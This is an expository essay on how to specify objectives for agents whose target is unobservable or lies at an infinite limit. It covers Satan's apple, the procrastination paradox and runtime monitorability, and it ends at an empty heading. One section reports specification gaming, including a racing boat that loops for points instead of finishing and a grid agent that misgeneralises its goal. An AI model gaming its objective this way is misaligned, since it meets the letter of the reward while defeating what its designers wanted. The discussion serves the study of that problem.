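# Specifying objectives for agents that optimise toward limits they cannot observe

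## What it means to optimise toward something that cannot be observed

Engineers direct an artificial agent by giving it an objective, a rule that scores every possible course of events and whose score the agent is meant to maximise. A chess program's score is easy to read because games end and the rules determine who won. Other objectives never reach a point where anyone can read the score. "Keep returning to this door forever" refers to an endless course of events, "find the best possible design" to a maximum whose value may be unknown, and "do what we would want after unlimited reflection" to the end of a process that nobody will complete. A designer can state any of these in a sentence, and an agent may even do well at them, but no record would show how well.

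The problem belongs mainly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Decision theory, formal learning theory and runtime verification (checking a running system against a written requirement) can also contribute. Below, "the target" means the objective the designer cares about, which may differ from what is measured.

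### Agents, objectives and values

An agent is anything that takes actions in response to what it observes, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent acts, and the environment moves to a next state, perhaps partly by chance. The agent's policy is the rule that tells it what to do given what has happened so far. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the usual way to build an objective is to add those numbers up. (Much of machine learning works with error rates to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, but as Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out, the terms are roughly equivalent.)

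Adding up rewards is only one way to score a course of events. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, start from something more general. Let $S$ be the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. If a policy runs forever, it produces an endless path $w = s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots$, and an objective is a function

$$\kappa : (S \times A)^\omega \to \mathbb{R}$$

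that maps each endless path to a number (the $\omega$ marks sequences without end). Chance can lead the same policy down many different paths, so the value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected score, $V^\pi = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(w)]$, averaged over the paths in proportion to their probability. The optimal value is $V^* = \sup_\pi V^\pi$. The supremum is the lowest ceiling on the values of all policies, which no policy need attain.

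The discounted sum of rewards, $\kappa(w) = \sum_i \gamma^i r(s_i, a_i)$, is a special case. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the fiftieth step adds at most about 0.05 to a total that can reach 10, so the first fifty steps are enough to estimate the total closely. The general definition does not guarantee that any finite number of steps is enough, because $\kappa$ takes an entire infinite path as its input, and no agent or designer can observe all of it.

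### The patrol, the packing and the empty room

Suppose a patrol robot must return to a certain door infinitely often. Its score is 1 if it visits the door infinitely many times and 0 otherwise. Engineers write yes-or-no objectives like this in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about endless sequences, such as "at every moment, another visit to the door still lies ahead". The score depends on the robot's entire infinite path, so no finite log can determine it. If the robot has visited the door every hour for ten years, its score is 1 if the visits continue forever, but 0 if it gets stuck under a shelf tomorrow and never returns. Ten years without a visit wouldn't determine the score either, because the robot could still come back and visit every hour from then on.

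Randomness makes this problem worse. The value of a patrol policy is the probability that the robot never stops returning. Suppose the robot has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down for good each night, independently of other nights. It will then certainly break down eventually, so the value of its policy is zero, but there is a 69% chance that the first year's log contains no breakdown.

A program searching for the densest packing of equal spheres in five-dimensional space can score any repeating pattern exactly, because its density, the share of space that the spheres fill, is a matter of arithmetic. *The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* (2025) defines the packing density of a space as the supremum of the densities of all packings. The program does not have this value to compare its scores with, and cannot determine it by scoring more candidates, however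 many it tries.

Mathematicians have found the maximum density of a sphere packing in very few dimensions. *Model-Based and Sample-Efficient AI-Assisted Math Discovery in Sphere Packing* (2025) lists 2, 3, 8 and 24, and dimension 1 is trivial. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026) reports that people and an AI model called Gauss have together written a complete proof for dimension 8 in Lean, a system that checks proofs mechanically. The maximum can therefore be known in some cases, but establishing it took a proof about all packings.

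In dimension 4, Korkine and Zolotareff showed in the 1870s that the $D_4$ lattice, which fills $\pi^2/16$ or about 62% of the space, is the densest of the regular, grid-like sphere packings. They did not settle whether an irregular packing could be denser. Bhattacharjee, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture*, claim to prove that none is, but the proof has not yet been independently confirmed. If they are right, mathematicians had the best packing for about 150 years without being able to prove it was the best, just as an agent can reach a maximum without recognising it.

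For dimension 5, a sister problem gives a feel for the gap. The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size at once. In five dimensions, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the best known arrangement has 40 balls and the best proven ceiling is 44. The researchers behind that work used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for mathematical constructions. It could in principle raise the 40 by exhibiting a better arrangement, but they had no framework for using it to bring down the 44. (Other kinds of machine search do work on ceilings: *Model-Based and Sample-Efficient AI-Assisted Math Discovery in Sphere Packing* reports new upper bounds on packing density in dimensions 4 to 16.)

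In the last example, the score itself is unobserved, even though it involves no infinity and no unknown maximum. A robot cleans a room that nobody enters, and the owner wants the floor clean. The floor is clean to some definite degree at every hour, so the score over a week is a finite sum. But the robot's sensors record its route and the dust in its bin, not the state of the floor.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies a formal version of this situation. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an environment whose next state depends only on the current state and action. The paper adds a monitor to this model. At each step the environment generates a reward, and the monitor either passes the true number to the agent or returns a blank. In one example, a human supervisor gives the rewards and then leaves.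 The agent receives no more numbers, but its task is the same because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. If the monitor always hides even one reward, there may be infinitely many environments that look identical to the agent but have different rewards, and then no learning method can guarantee the best policy.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) distinguishes problems where an agent may not observe its reward from the better-known case of partially observable environments, where it may not observe part of the state. A cleaning robot can know its exact position and still not know its score.

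It also matters who cannot observe the target. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats the designer's stream of observations as separate from the agent's and allows goals to refer to the designer's. The room nobody enters has no camera, but if one sent a feed to the owner's phone, the owner could see the target and at least step in, even though the robot would know no more than before.

### Vague, expensive and late objectives

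Many other objectives that people call unobservable are vague instead. If the robot is told to keep the room pleasant, two visitors with all the time and light they need could disagree about whether it is pleasant without either missing a fact, because the objective doesn't yet define a score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes human preferences in general as vague and dependent on context, with many edge cases left implicit, and concludes that specifying them exhaustively is infeasible. The patrol objective is mathematically precise, but nobody can read its score from a log. An objective can have both problems, and better wording helps only with vagueness. For example, "what we would want after unlimited reflection" doesn't specify who reflects or by what method, and it also refers to an endpoint that no one will reach.

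A different obstacle is that observing the target can be expensive. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent moves about a small grid with a button that switches monitoring on and off. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but incurs a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the rightmost cell with monitoring off and collect a reward there without seeing it, but the agent has to press the button and take the penalty at some point to learn this. A designer with a large enough budget can treat such a target as an ordinary visible one and only has to decide how often to observe it.

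A score that arrives late can still be observed. A robot searching a building for a lost key may earn zero for hours before it finds the key and logs a success. Such sparse rewards are hard to learn from, but *Beyond Optimism* notes that they are observable at every step, including the zeros. Waiting is enough in this case, but not for the patrol robot or the packing program. The patrol robot never makes a final visit that settles its score, and the packing program may have found its best packing on the first afternoon without any later result confirming it.

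### What the designer wants, writes down and gets

The target usually differs from the instructions given to the agent, although the discussion so far has treated them as the same. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses Ortega and Maini's (2018) distinction between the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, and the design specification, which is what the designer implements. A third term, the revealed specification, refers to what the system does in practice. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the three as wishes, blueprint and behaviour.

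Rudner and Toner illustrate the wish, the blueprint and the behaviour with a robot that has to move a mug. The wish is that the robot moves the mug in reasonable time and that nothing breaks. The blueprint might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The behaviour is what the robot actually does.

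The gap between wishes and blueprint opens when the designer writes down something simpler than what they meant. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call behaviour that fulfils the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome "specification gaming". Such behaviour is older than computers, and animals do it as well as people. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler rewarded it with fish for bringing trash. The dolphin stored trash in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces to exchange for one fish each.

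An agent's behaviour can also depart from a correct specification. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. Shields earn nothing, but a shield and a monster destroy each other on contact. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and another on episodes of 200, then ran both for 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent earns much the same in that period whether it prefers shields always or only when monsters are present. Later, when the monsters were often gone, the agent trained on short episodes kept gathering shields at the expense of apples, although its reward function had been correct from the start. The researchers designed many of their examples to produce this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often it does.

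The same experiment shows why the word "revealed" is awkward. While the monsters lasted, several goals fitted the short-trained agent's behaviour equally well. Shah and colleagues therefore hold that there is no unique revealed objective, because which goals fit depends on the setting in which one observes the agent. This is a serious limitation when the target concerns the endless future, because every observer sees only the early part of the path.

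The last comparison, between wishes and behaviour, is the one the designer ultimately cares about, and it does not reduce neatly to the other two. Rudner and Toner describe a boat in a racing game that earned more points by looping in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, than by finishing the race. A less capable learner might never have discovered the loop and might have finished the race. Its behaviour would then have matched the wish even though the blueprint was just as flawed, and with a little more training it could have found the loop.

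Each comparison also needs different information. Comparing behaviour with the blueprint requires adding up the written reward. People can compare the blueprint with the wishes by reading the blueprint and arguing about cases before anything runs. Comparing behaviour with the wishes requires the target score, or at least some evidence about it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the term validation for ensuring that a specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society, which it phrases as the question "did I build the right system?" That question has a definite answer for the robot in the empty room, but nobody can check it.

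A designer who still wants to give an agent such a target has four questions to answer first. Is the objective well defined, meaning that every path has a score and some policy is best? What evidence bears on it, given that ten years of punctual visits are compatible with either outcome? If the agent cannot learn from the target directly, what objective should the designer write down instead? If the agent does very well on the written objective but badly on the target, how would anyone notice?

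## Objectives with no best option, and objectives that jump at the limit

An objective can give every course of events an exact score and still leave an agent with no best policy. Suppose the policies open to the agent score 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. The maximum of a set of scores is a score in the set that no other score exceeds. This set has no maximum, because every score has a larger one after it. It does have a supremum, which is the smallest number that no score exceeds and need not be a score itself. The supremum here is 1, because no score exceeds 1 and the scores eventually pass any number below 1. It is also the limit of the sequence, which means that for any margin, however small, all the scores from some point onward lie within that margin of 1.

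When an agent has infinitely many options, there may be no best one, and then "do the best you can" does not specify an action. The instruction probably sounds complete because a finite list of options always has a best one.

### A button worth more later

Suppose a robot has a button that it can press once. If it presses after waiting $t$ steps, it earns $1 - \frac{1}{t+1}$, and if it never presses, it earns 0. Pressing immediately earns nothing, waiting one step earns 0.5, waiting nine earns 0.9 and waiting ninety-nine earns 0.99. One further step of waiting always adds

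$$\left(1-\frac{1}{t+2}\right)-\left(1-\frac{1}{t+1}\right)=\frac{1}{(t+1)(t+2)},$$

which is small but positive. Every plan to press at a particular step therefore loses to the plan to press one step later. The supremum of the payoffs is 1, no plan attains it, and a robot that accepts every improvement waits forever and earns 0.

Randomising doesn't produce a best plan either, because an average of numbers below 1 is itself below 1. But it can get the robot close to 1 without a step counter. If the robot presses with probability $q$ at each step, its expected payoff is $1 + \frac{q \ln q}{1-q}$, or about 0.993 for $q = 0.001$. Smaller positive values of $q$ do better still, but at $q = 0$ the robot never presses and the payoff drops to 0.

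Designers can easily build the endless wait into a machine by accident. A common method in reinforcement learning is to value each action by the best total still obtainable after it, then take the action with the highest value. In the button example, pressing now is worth less than 1, while waiting is worth 1 because payoffs arbitrarily close to 1 remain available. The robot waits, makes the same comparison at the next step, and waits again. Its valuations are correct at every step, but it never collects any of those payoffs.

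In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that God offers you any finite lifespan you name. If a longer life is always better, no choice is best. When the value of a longer life has a ceiling, they think one can at least give the vague advice to name a very large number, which will bring you very close to the ceiling. When the value grows in proportion to the length, there is no ceiling to approach, and one can only rank the options, with two years better than one and three better than two.

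Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, turns the advice into a rule for cases where no act has the highest expected utility (decision theory's term for an expected score). If the expected utilities have an upper bound, the agent may choose any act whose expected utility is within some tiny fixed margin of the least upper bound. If they have no upper bound, it may choose any act whose expected utility exceeds some huge fixed number.

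### Satan's apple

The button robot had only one decision to make, when to press. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's best-known puzzle splits the decision into infinitely many small ones. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and each is worth its size to her. Satan makes the offers faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Eve can take any finite number of pieces without penalty. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden and she loses 10 units of value.

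Satan asks Eve to think about the first piece alone. If she is going to take only finitely many of the others, the first piece gives her more apple and no penalty. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she loses the Garden anyway and may as well have the extra apple. So she should take the first piece, and the same argument applies to every other piece. Eve takes them all, gains 1 from the apple, loses 10 from being expelled from the Garden, and ends at −9. Refusing every piece would have left her at 0, and stopping after ten pieces would have given her more than 0.999.

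The puzzle rests on three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Each piece is worth taking, whatever Eve does about the others.
2. If each choice is right on its own, making all of them together is right.
3. Taking every piece is a disaster.

The disaster is part of the story, so the only way to deny it is to deny that Eve could have these preferences. But her preferences, for apple over no apple and for Eden over any amount of apple, don't look incoherent. Arntzenius and colleagues treat the objection that nobody will ever face infinitely many offers as a last resort, because banning infinite cases from decision theory would be ad hoc and would not explain what went wrong in the reasoning.

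Each piece is worth taking if Eve's other choices stay fixed, because adding piece $k$ to any selection raises its value by $2^{-k}$ and never turns a finite selection into an infinite one.

Arntzenius and colleagues use an example about clothes to explain why it seems so natural to move from single choices to all of them together. Suppose your green trousers go better than any other trousers with every combination of shirt, socks and shoes. If your wardrobe is finite, some outfit is the best one, and it must include the green trousers, since swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. This argument works only because a best outfit exists. Eve has no best selection of pieces, because any finite selection is worse than a larger finite one, and every infinite selection is worse than taking nothing. So the separate reasons for taking each piece don't together give her a reason to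 take them all, and if she has to settle her whole selection at once, she should take a very large finite number.

### Binding oneself to a plan

The problem is harder if Eve decides piece by piece. She might resolve to take the first million and no more, but once she has the million, the next piece is still an improvement, so she has every reason to break her resolution. Arntzenius and colleagues therefore think that how she fares depends on whether she can bind herself, meaning commit irrevocably to a course of action. If she can, she binds herself to taking some large finite number of pieces and stays in the Garden. If she can't, she has to ask how taking this piece would affect her later choices. If she believes that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, she ought to refuse it.

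But suppose Eve is certain that none of her choices influences any later one. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that reason then requires her to take every piece and lose the Garden. To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an endless row of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do. He can only add piece 37 to whatever Eve will have, so he should. On this view, nobody has reasoned badly, and Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself.

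Eve's binding has to be extremely firm. A footnote credits Jamie Dreier with observing that if she has even a one in ten million chance of accepting each later piece, independently of the rest, she will with probability 1 accept infinitely many. Slips of this kind help the button robot. A robot that waits forever on principle, but has a one in ten million chance of pressing by accident at each step, is certain to press eventually and can expect to earn very nearly 1.

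Another footnote describes a case much like that of the patrol robot that must return to a door infinitely often. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Unlike Eve, Fred has a best plan, which is to say "1" every time. But no single answer affects whether he wins, so he can say "0" on every occasion without making a mistake on any of them. Arntzenius and colleagues fault him only if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1" but didn't. Likewise, if the patrol robot picks each action by how that action affects the score, it has no reason to go to the door on any given day.

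Meacham objects that this reasoning excuses decision theory too easily. It assumes that if a theory gives a bad result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. But an Eve who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different problem. The theory's success in that problem doesn't improve its advice to an Eve who cannot bind herself. An omniscient agent might also have avoided the trouble, but we don't excuse a theory's bad advice on that ground.

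He grants that the excuse would work if every decision rule led an unbound Eve to ruin, but some don't, including one he constructs and calls cohesive decision theory. An agent following it works out which overall strategy is best by the beliefs and values she started with, then does whatever that strategy prescribes. In effect, she acts as she would have bound herself to act, and she needs no special willpower to do so. In the apple case, the theory permits Eve to stop at some point but does not oblige her to. Rules from Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen do oblige her to stop if she had planned to. The drawback is that an Eve who follows such a rule must at some point refuse a piece that would, by her own reckoning, leave her better off at no risk.

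For someone designing an agent, Meacham's position is the stronger one. The designer chooses the decision rule, and a rule that predictably leaves the agent outside the Garden is a poor choice whether or not philosophers call it rational.

### Discontinuity at infinity

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek, 2014) calls the general pattern "discontinuity at infinity". An infinite sequence of choices, each apparently backed by sound principles, converges to a "limit choice" that is worth much less than the value the sequence approaches. Taking the first $n$ pieces of apple is worth $1 - 2^{-n}$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows, but taking all of them is worth −9. The value of pressing the button after $t$ steps also approaches 1 as $t$ grows, but never pressing it is worth 0.

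Two more stories from Arntzenius and colleagues have this structure. A man in Purgatory accepts a day in Hell in return for two days in Heaven, but each evening, before he can collect, he gets the same offer and accepts it again, so he spends eternity in Hell. Another man receives ten numbered roubles and burns the lowest-numbered one he holds, and he repeats this infinitely many times within an hour. His pile grows by nine roubles each time, yet at the end of the hour he has none, because he burned every rouble at some point.

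These agents somewhat resemble people with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Philosophers usually call circular preferences irrational because a trader could keep charging such a person a small fee for each swap indefinitely, a scheme known as a money pump. The same scheme works on the button robot, which will accept every time if a trader charges it half of what each wait would gain. The gains add up to 1, so the robot pays 0.5 in total and earns nothing. Bartha and colleagues point out that agents like this have no obvious flaw in their preferences. They examine several possible solutions, including binding and accounts of how an agent's inclinations shift while it deliberates. They conclude that if none of these works, money pump arguments are invalid.

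Continuity is the property that rules out such jumps. In the definition that Yang and colleagues use, an objective $\kappa$ is uniformly continuous if for any margin $\epsilon > 0$ there is a number of steps $H$ such that

$$w \text{ and } w' \text{ agree on their first } H \text{ steps} \;\Rightarrow\; |\kappa(w) - \kappa(w')| \le \epsilon .$$

In other words, a long enough beginning fixes the score as closely as anyone wants, whatever happens afterwards. (Ordinary continuity lets the required $H$ vary from path to path. With finitely many states and actions the two notions coincide.)

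The button objective fails this test. For any $H$, the path on which the robot never presses and the path on which it presses after exactly $H$ waits have the same first $H$ steps, but their scores differ by $1 - \frac{1}{H+1}$, which is at least a half for any $H$ of 1 or more. The patrol objective fails more thoroughly. Pressing the button fixes the score, so the button objective jumps only at the endless wait, whereas no finite number of steps fixes a patrol's score.

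A continuous objective over finitely many states and actions always has a best policy. Because there are finitely many things to do at each step, any sequence of policies whose scores approach the supremum has a subsequence that converges step by step to a single limit policy. If the objective is continuous, the limit policy's score is the limit of their scores, which is the supremum, so the limit policy is a best one. This argument fails for the button because the plans "press after $t$ steps" converge to never pressing, where the objective jumps. An objective can still have a best policy without being continuous. The patrol objective does, since going to the door every hour attains the maximum if nothing breaks.

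### The procrastination paradox

If the robot instead earns 1 no matter when it presses the button, and 0 if it never does, waiting brings no gain and pressing at once is a best policy. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes how an agent might still wait forever, which it calls the procrastination paradox. The agent reasons: "If I wait, then at the next step I will either press, or have found an argument showing that I will press later. Either way the press will happen, so I may wait." At the next step its situation is the same, so it reaches the same conclusion. It never presses, because each claim that a press is coming rests on the next such claim.

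Fallenstein and Soares study this procrastination in agents that act on mathematical proofs. Such an agent has a default action, here pressing, and departs from it only if it has a proof that something else does at least as well. To prove this about waiting, the agent has to rely on proofs that its future self will find, so it needs a principle that whatever its future self proves is true. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own theorems true is inconsistent. An agent that uses ordinary set theory, which doesn't contain the principle, can't justify waiting, so it presses. But for the same reason, it can't justify even obviously safe changes to its own program. Fallenstein and Soares call this second problem the Löbian obstacle and warn that a solution to it must not bring the procrastination back.

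Giving each successor its own theory does not solve the problem. Suppose agent $i$ reasons in a theory $T_i$ with axioms saying that whatever the next theory, $T_{i+1}$, proves is true. Each agent waits if it finds a proof that a later agent will press, and presses otherwise. Agent $i$ can then prove in $T_i$ that the next agent will either press or have a proof that a later one will. By the axioms of $T_i$, such a proof is correct, so agent $i$ concludes that some later agent will press, and waits. Every other agent does the same, so nobody presses, and every theory in the chain has proved something false. The theories may still be consistent, because they allow for nonstandard number systems in which the press happens at a step after all the ordinary ones.

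A version with reflective oracles shows something weaker, because its agents can wait but, unlike the proof-based agents, do not have to. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even when the program consults the oracle itself. Each agent must press if the oracle puts the probability of a later press below 1, and may do as it likes otherwise. Suppose that the oracle always gives probability 1. Its answer for "agent 5 or a later one will press" then agrees with its answer for agent 6, which agrees with its answer for agent 7, and so on. These answers are consistent whether every agent presses or none ever does. According to Fallenstein and Soares, a system by Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities also runs into the paradox, in almost the same form as the proof-based systems.

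In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for another basis for trust between successive agents. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. They study versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best from its starting point, much as it would under Meacham's cohesive rule.

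### What each repair gives up

The smallest change is to accept any plan within a fixed margin of the supremum. With a margin of 0.01, the button robot may press after any wait of 99 steps or more. The margin is arbitrary, and the robot may pick a plan that it knows to be worse than another, but this is a weak objection when no plan is best. It matters more that the robot applies the margin to whole plans. If it applies the margin to one step at a time, it may wait forever, because waiting always leaves payoffs near 1 available and so always qualifies. A margin also doesn't help with the procrastination paradox, where a best plan already exists.

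A designer can instead commit the robot to a finite stopping point, such as step 1,000, which earns about 0.999. At that step, waiting once more would add about a millionth, so a robot that can reconsider will wait again. Preventing this is easier for software than for Eve, because the designer can write the number into the program and leave out the ability to reconsider. But a fixed number would also keep the robot from responding if it learned at step 500 that the button will stop working at step 600, so the designer should commit it to a plan that covers such news. A stopping point doesn't help with the patrol, because the owner doesn't want it to stop.

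Making the objective continuous changes what the agent aims for. If the payoff shrinks by 10% for each step of waiting, the robot does best to press after three steps, which would have earned 0.75 on the original scale. If it shrinks by 1%, nine and ten steps tie for best. The calculation is the same if the payoff doesn't shrink but the robot has a 10% or 1% chance of breaking down at each step. The shrinkage then reflects a real risk and doesn't distort the objective. Continuity alone is not enough, because giving the endless wait a score of 1 would also remove the jump, but the best policy would then be never to press.

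Continuous objectives have other advantages. Yang, Littman and Carbin show that agents can learn the computable ones from a bounded amount of experience. Fallenstein and Soares use discounting, which shrinks later rewards in this way, to make it safer for agents to trust their successors. They describe an endless chain of theories that prove only true statements. Each agent accepts its successor's theorems only if they have the form "at every time, such-and-such holds", where a computer could check each time separately. A comparison of two discounted totals can have that form, because the rewards after any step have a known upper bound, but "At some time, someone will press" does not. An agent can then justify an indefinite series of changes to itself.

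But some people may have good reason to want a discontinuous objective. Anyone who thinks it is much better for a civilisation to last forever than to end, however late, has such an objective, because a continuous one would imply that an ending hardly matters if it comes late enough.

The last repair restricts the chain of successors rather than the payoffs. It requires the chain to be well-founded, meaning that it cannot go on forever, for example because each agent carries a counter that must be lower than its predecessor's. The last agent then has no successor to rely on and has to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares discuss a version in which the first agent uses a theory $T_7$ that proves the theorems of $T_6$ true, its successor uses $T_6$, and so on down to ordinary set theory at $T_0$. They don't find this very satisfactory, because the agent can rewrite itself only seven times.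 The first agent could start with a larger number, and any number works for the button that always pays 1. But if the button pays more when pressed later, a larger number is always better, so choosing the starting number is the original problem again.

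## What finite observation can establish about a limit

The patrol objective has a best policy, but no log shows that policy's score. How much the owner can establish about an objective from a log depends on the objective's logical form and on what the owner already knows about the robot.

### Always, eventually and infinitely often

Linear temporal logic (LTL), the notation engineers use for objectives like the patrol, starts from facts that hold or fail at a single step, such as $d$, "the robot is at the door". Temporal operators turn these facts into claims about an endless path:

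- $\Box d$, "always $d$", means that $d$ holds at this step and at every later one.
- $\Diamond d$, "eventually $d$", means that $d$ holds at this step or at some later one.
- $\Box\Diamond d$, "infinitely often $d$", means that at every step, $d$ holds then or later.

The order of the operators matters. $\Diamond\Box d$ means that from some step onward the robot is always at the door. A robot that visits the door every hour and leaves again satisfies $\Box\Diamond d$ but not $\Diamond\Box d$.

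An observer only ever has a finite beginning of an endless path, called a prefix. A prefix is good for a claim if the claim is true on every endless path that begins with it, and bad if the claim is false on every such path. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) states this in set notation. If $L$ is the set of paths on which the claim is true and $u\Sigma^\omega$ is the set of endless paths that begin with $u$, then $u$ is good when $u\Sigma^\omega \subseteq L$ and bad when $u\Sigma^\omega \cap L = \emptyset$. "Good" means only that the prefix guarantees the claim is true, so a log that ends in a crash is a good prefix for "the robot eventually crashes".

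"The robot never collides with anything" is a safety property, meaning that every path that violates it has a bad prefix. The log up to the first collision is a bad prefix, since nothing later can undo the collision. But no collision-free log is a good prefix, because a collision could always come next. "The robot eventually presses the button" is a co-safety property, meaning that every path that satisfies it has a good prefix. A log that includes a button press confirms it, but no log can refute it, because the robot could still press the button later. A few properties are both, such as "the robot is at the door at the next step", which one more observation settles either way.

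A claim is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would settle it. In Bauer's notation, for every prefix $u$ there is a finite $v$ such that $uv$ is good or bad. This guarantees only that settling the claim remains possible. If the claim is that the robot eventually presses the button, and it never does, an observer will wait forever, even though a press at any moment would have settled the claim.

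### Why no record settles a promise without a deadline

The standard example of a claim that is not monitorable is "every request is eventually acknowledged", or $\Box(r \to \Diamond a)$. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) proves this by continuing an arbitrary finite record of requests and acknowledgements in two ways.

1. Suppose that after $u$ an acknowledgement arrives at every step and nobody makes another request. Every request in $u$ then has an acknowledgement after it, so the claim is true. Therefore $u$ is not a bad prefix.
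2. Suppose instead that after $u$ a request arrives at every step and no acknowledgement ever comes. The first of these requests goes unanswered forever, so the claim is false. Therefore $u$ is not a good prefix.

Since $u$ could be any record, no record is good or bad. The claim could still fail after a billion requests have all been acknowledged promptly, and it could still hold when a request has been waiting for a century.

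The same argument covers the patrol, with visits in place of acknowledgements. A finite record cannot confirm or refute the opposite claim either, that the robot visits only finitely often. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) shows this for an event $r$ that is claimed to occur only finitely often. If a monitor accepts the claim after a finite record, $r$ could still occur infinitely often afterwards. If it rejects the claim, $r$ has occurred only finitely many times so far and might never occur again.

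The difficulty comes from requiring infinitely many visits rather than a finite number. "The robot visits the door at least $i$ times" is a co-safety property for every number $i$, and we can confirm these claims one after another from a working robot's log. "The robot visits the door infinitely often" is the conjunction of all of them. Amjad and colleagues use this family to show that a conjunction of infinitely many monitorable properties can be non-monitorable, although a conjunction of finitely many is always monitorable.

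Adding a deadline can make a claim's violations detectable. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can detect every violation of "every request is eventually followed by a grant within 5 time units", because it only has to wait five units after each request. It still cannot confirm the claim, since another request may follow. The result assumes that time keeps passing. If infinitely many events could occur within two minutes, as in the example of Satan's offers to Eve, a five-minute deadline might never arrive.

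The patrol's owner could likewise demand a visit at least once every 24 hours, and a longer gap would then refute the claim. But this objective is stricter, because a robot that returns every second day forever fails it despite satisfying the original.

### What a monitor should promise

Aceto and colleagues complained in 2019 that the field had no generally accepted notion of monitorability, and in 2026 it still has none. Amjad and colleagues call the question murky. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) notes several competing definitions in the literature and formalises three of them in a single logic. The disagreement is about how much a monitor must be able to do before a claim counts as "monitorable". People who disagree about that can still agree on which records settle which claims.

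Weak monitorability asks only that at least one finite record would settle the claim. The definition given above is stronger, because it asks that every record leave a settlement possible. Amjad and colleagues call it BLS monitorability, after Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. Amara and colleagues require a monitor that catches every violation or one that catches every satisfaction, which Aceto and colleagues call partial monitorability. The most demanding version, complete or strong monitorability, requires a monitor to catch both. The definitions give different answers for quite ordinary claims:

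| Claim about the robot | Weak | BLS | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the door at the next step | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Never collides | yes | yes | yes, violations | no |
| Eventually presses the button | yes | yes | yes, satisfactions | no |
| Never collides and eventually presses the button | yes | yes | no | no |
| At the door at the next step, or infinitely often | yes | no | no | no |
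| At the door infinitely often | no | no | no | no |

The fourth claim shows why an owner should care about the choice. It is BLS monitorable because a collision at any time would settle it. But a robot that avoids collisions and never presses the button violates the claim without setting off an alarm. An owner who needs to hear about every failure should ask for a monitor that catches every violation, even if the claim is BLS monitorable.

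Complete monitorability coincides with the continuity discussed earlier. A yes-or-no objective is continuous exactly when every path has a finite beginning that fixes the answer, that is, when it is both a safety and a co-safety property. Amjad and colleagues prove the corresponding statement in topological terms. They checked all their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, so the relations between their classes are settled.

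When runs can be finite as well as endless, as Aceto and colleagues allow, only trivial claims are completely monitorable. A run might end before its first event, so a complete monitor would have to give its verdict on the empty record. That verdict cannot change later, so it would have to be right for every run.

People can't expect a quick general test for whether an LTL claim is monitorable. Bauer argued that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which would make it as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, but no harder. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives the same lower bound on the difficulty but a much higher upper bound, so the worst-case difficulty may be less settled than Bauer's paper suggests. A narrower question is whether a monitor can catch every violation of a claim, and this can sometimes be determined from the claim's wording. Amara and colleagues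 show that a monitor can do so if every "until" without a time limit stands under an odd number of negations. "Eventually" counts as a kind of "until", so "never collides", which means "not eventually a collision", has one negation and meets the condition.

Real records also contain errors. Ferguson and colleagues mention that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and they ask which claims are immune to a given kind of corruption. The claim that visits recur infinitely often is immune to any finite number of errors, because changing a million log entries doesn't change how many visits come later. For the same reason, a finite log can't show whether the claim is true.

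### Being right without being able to announce it

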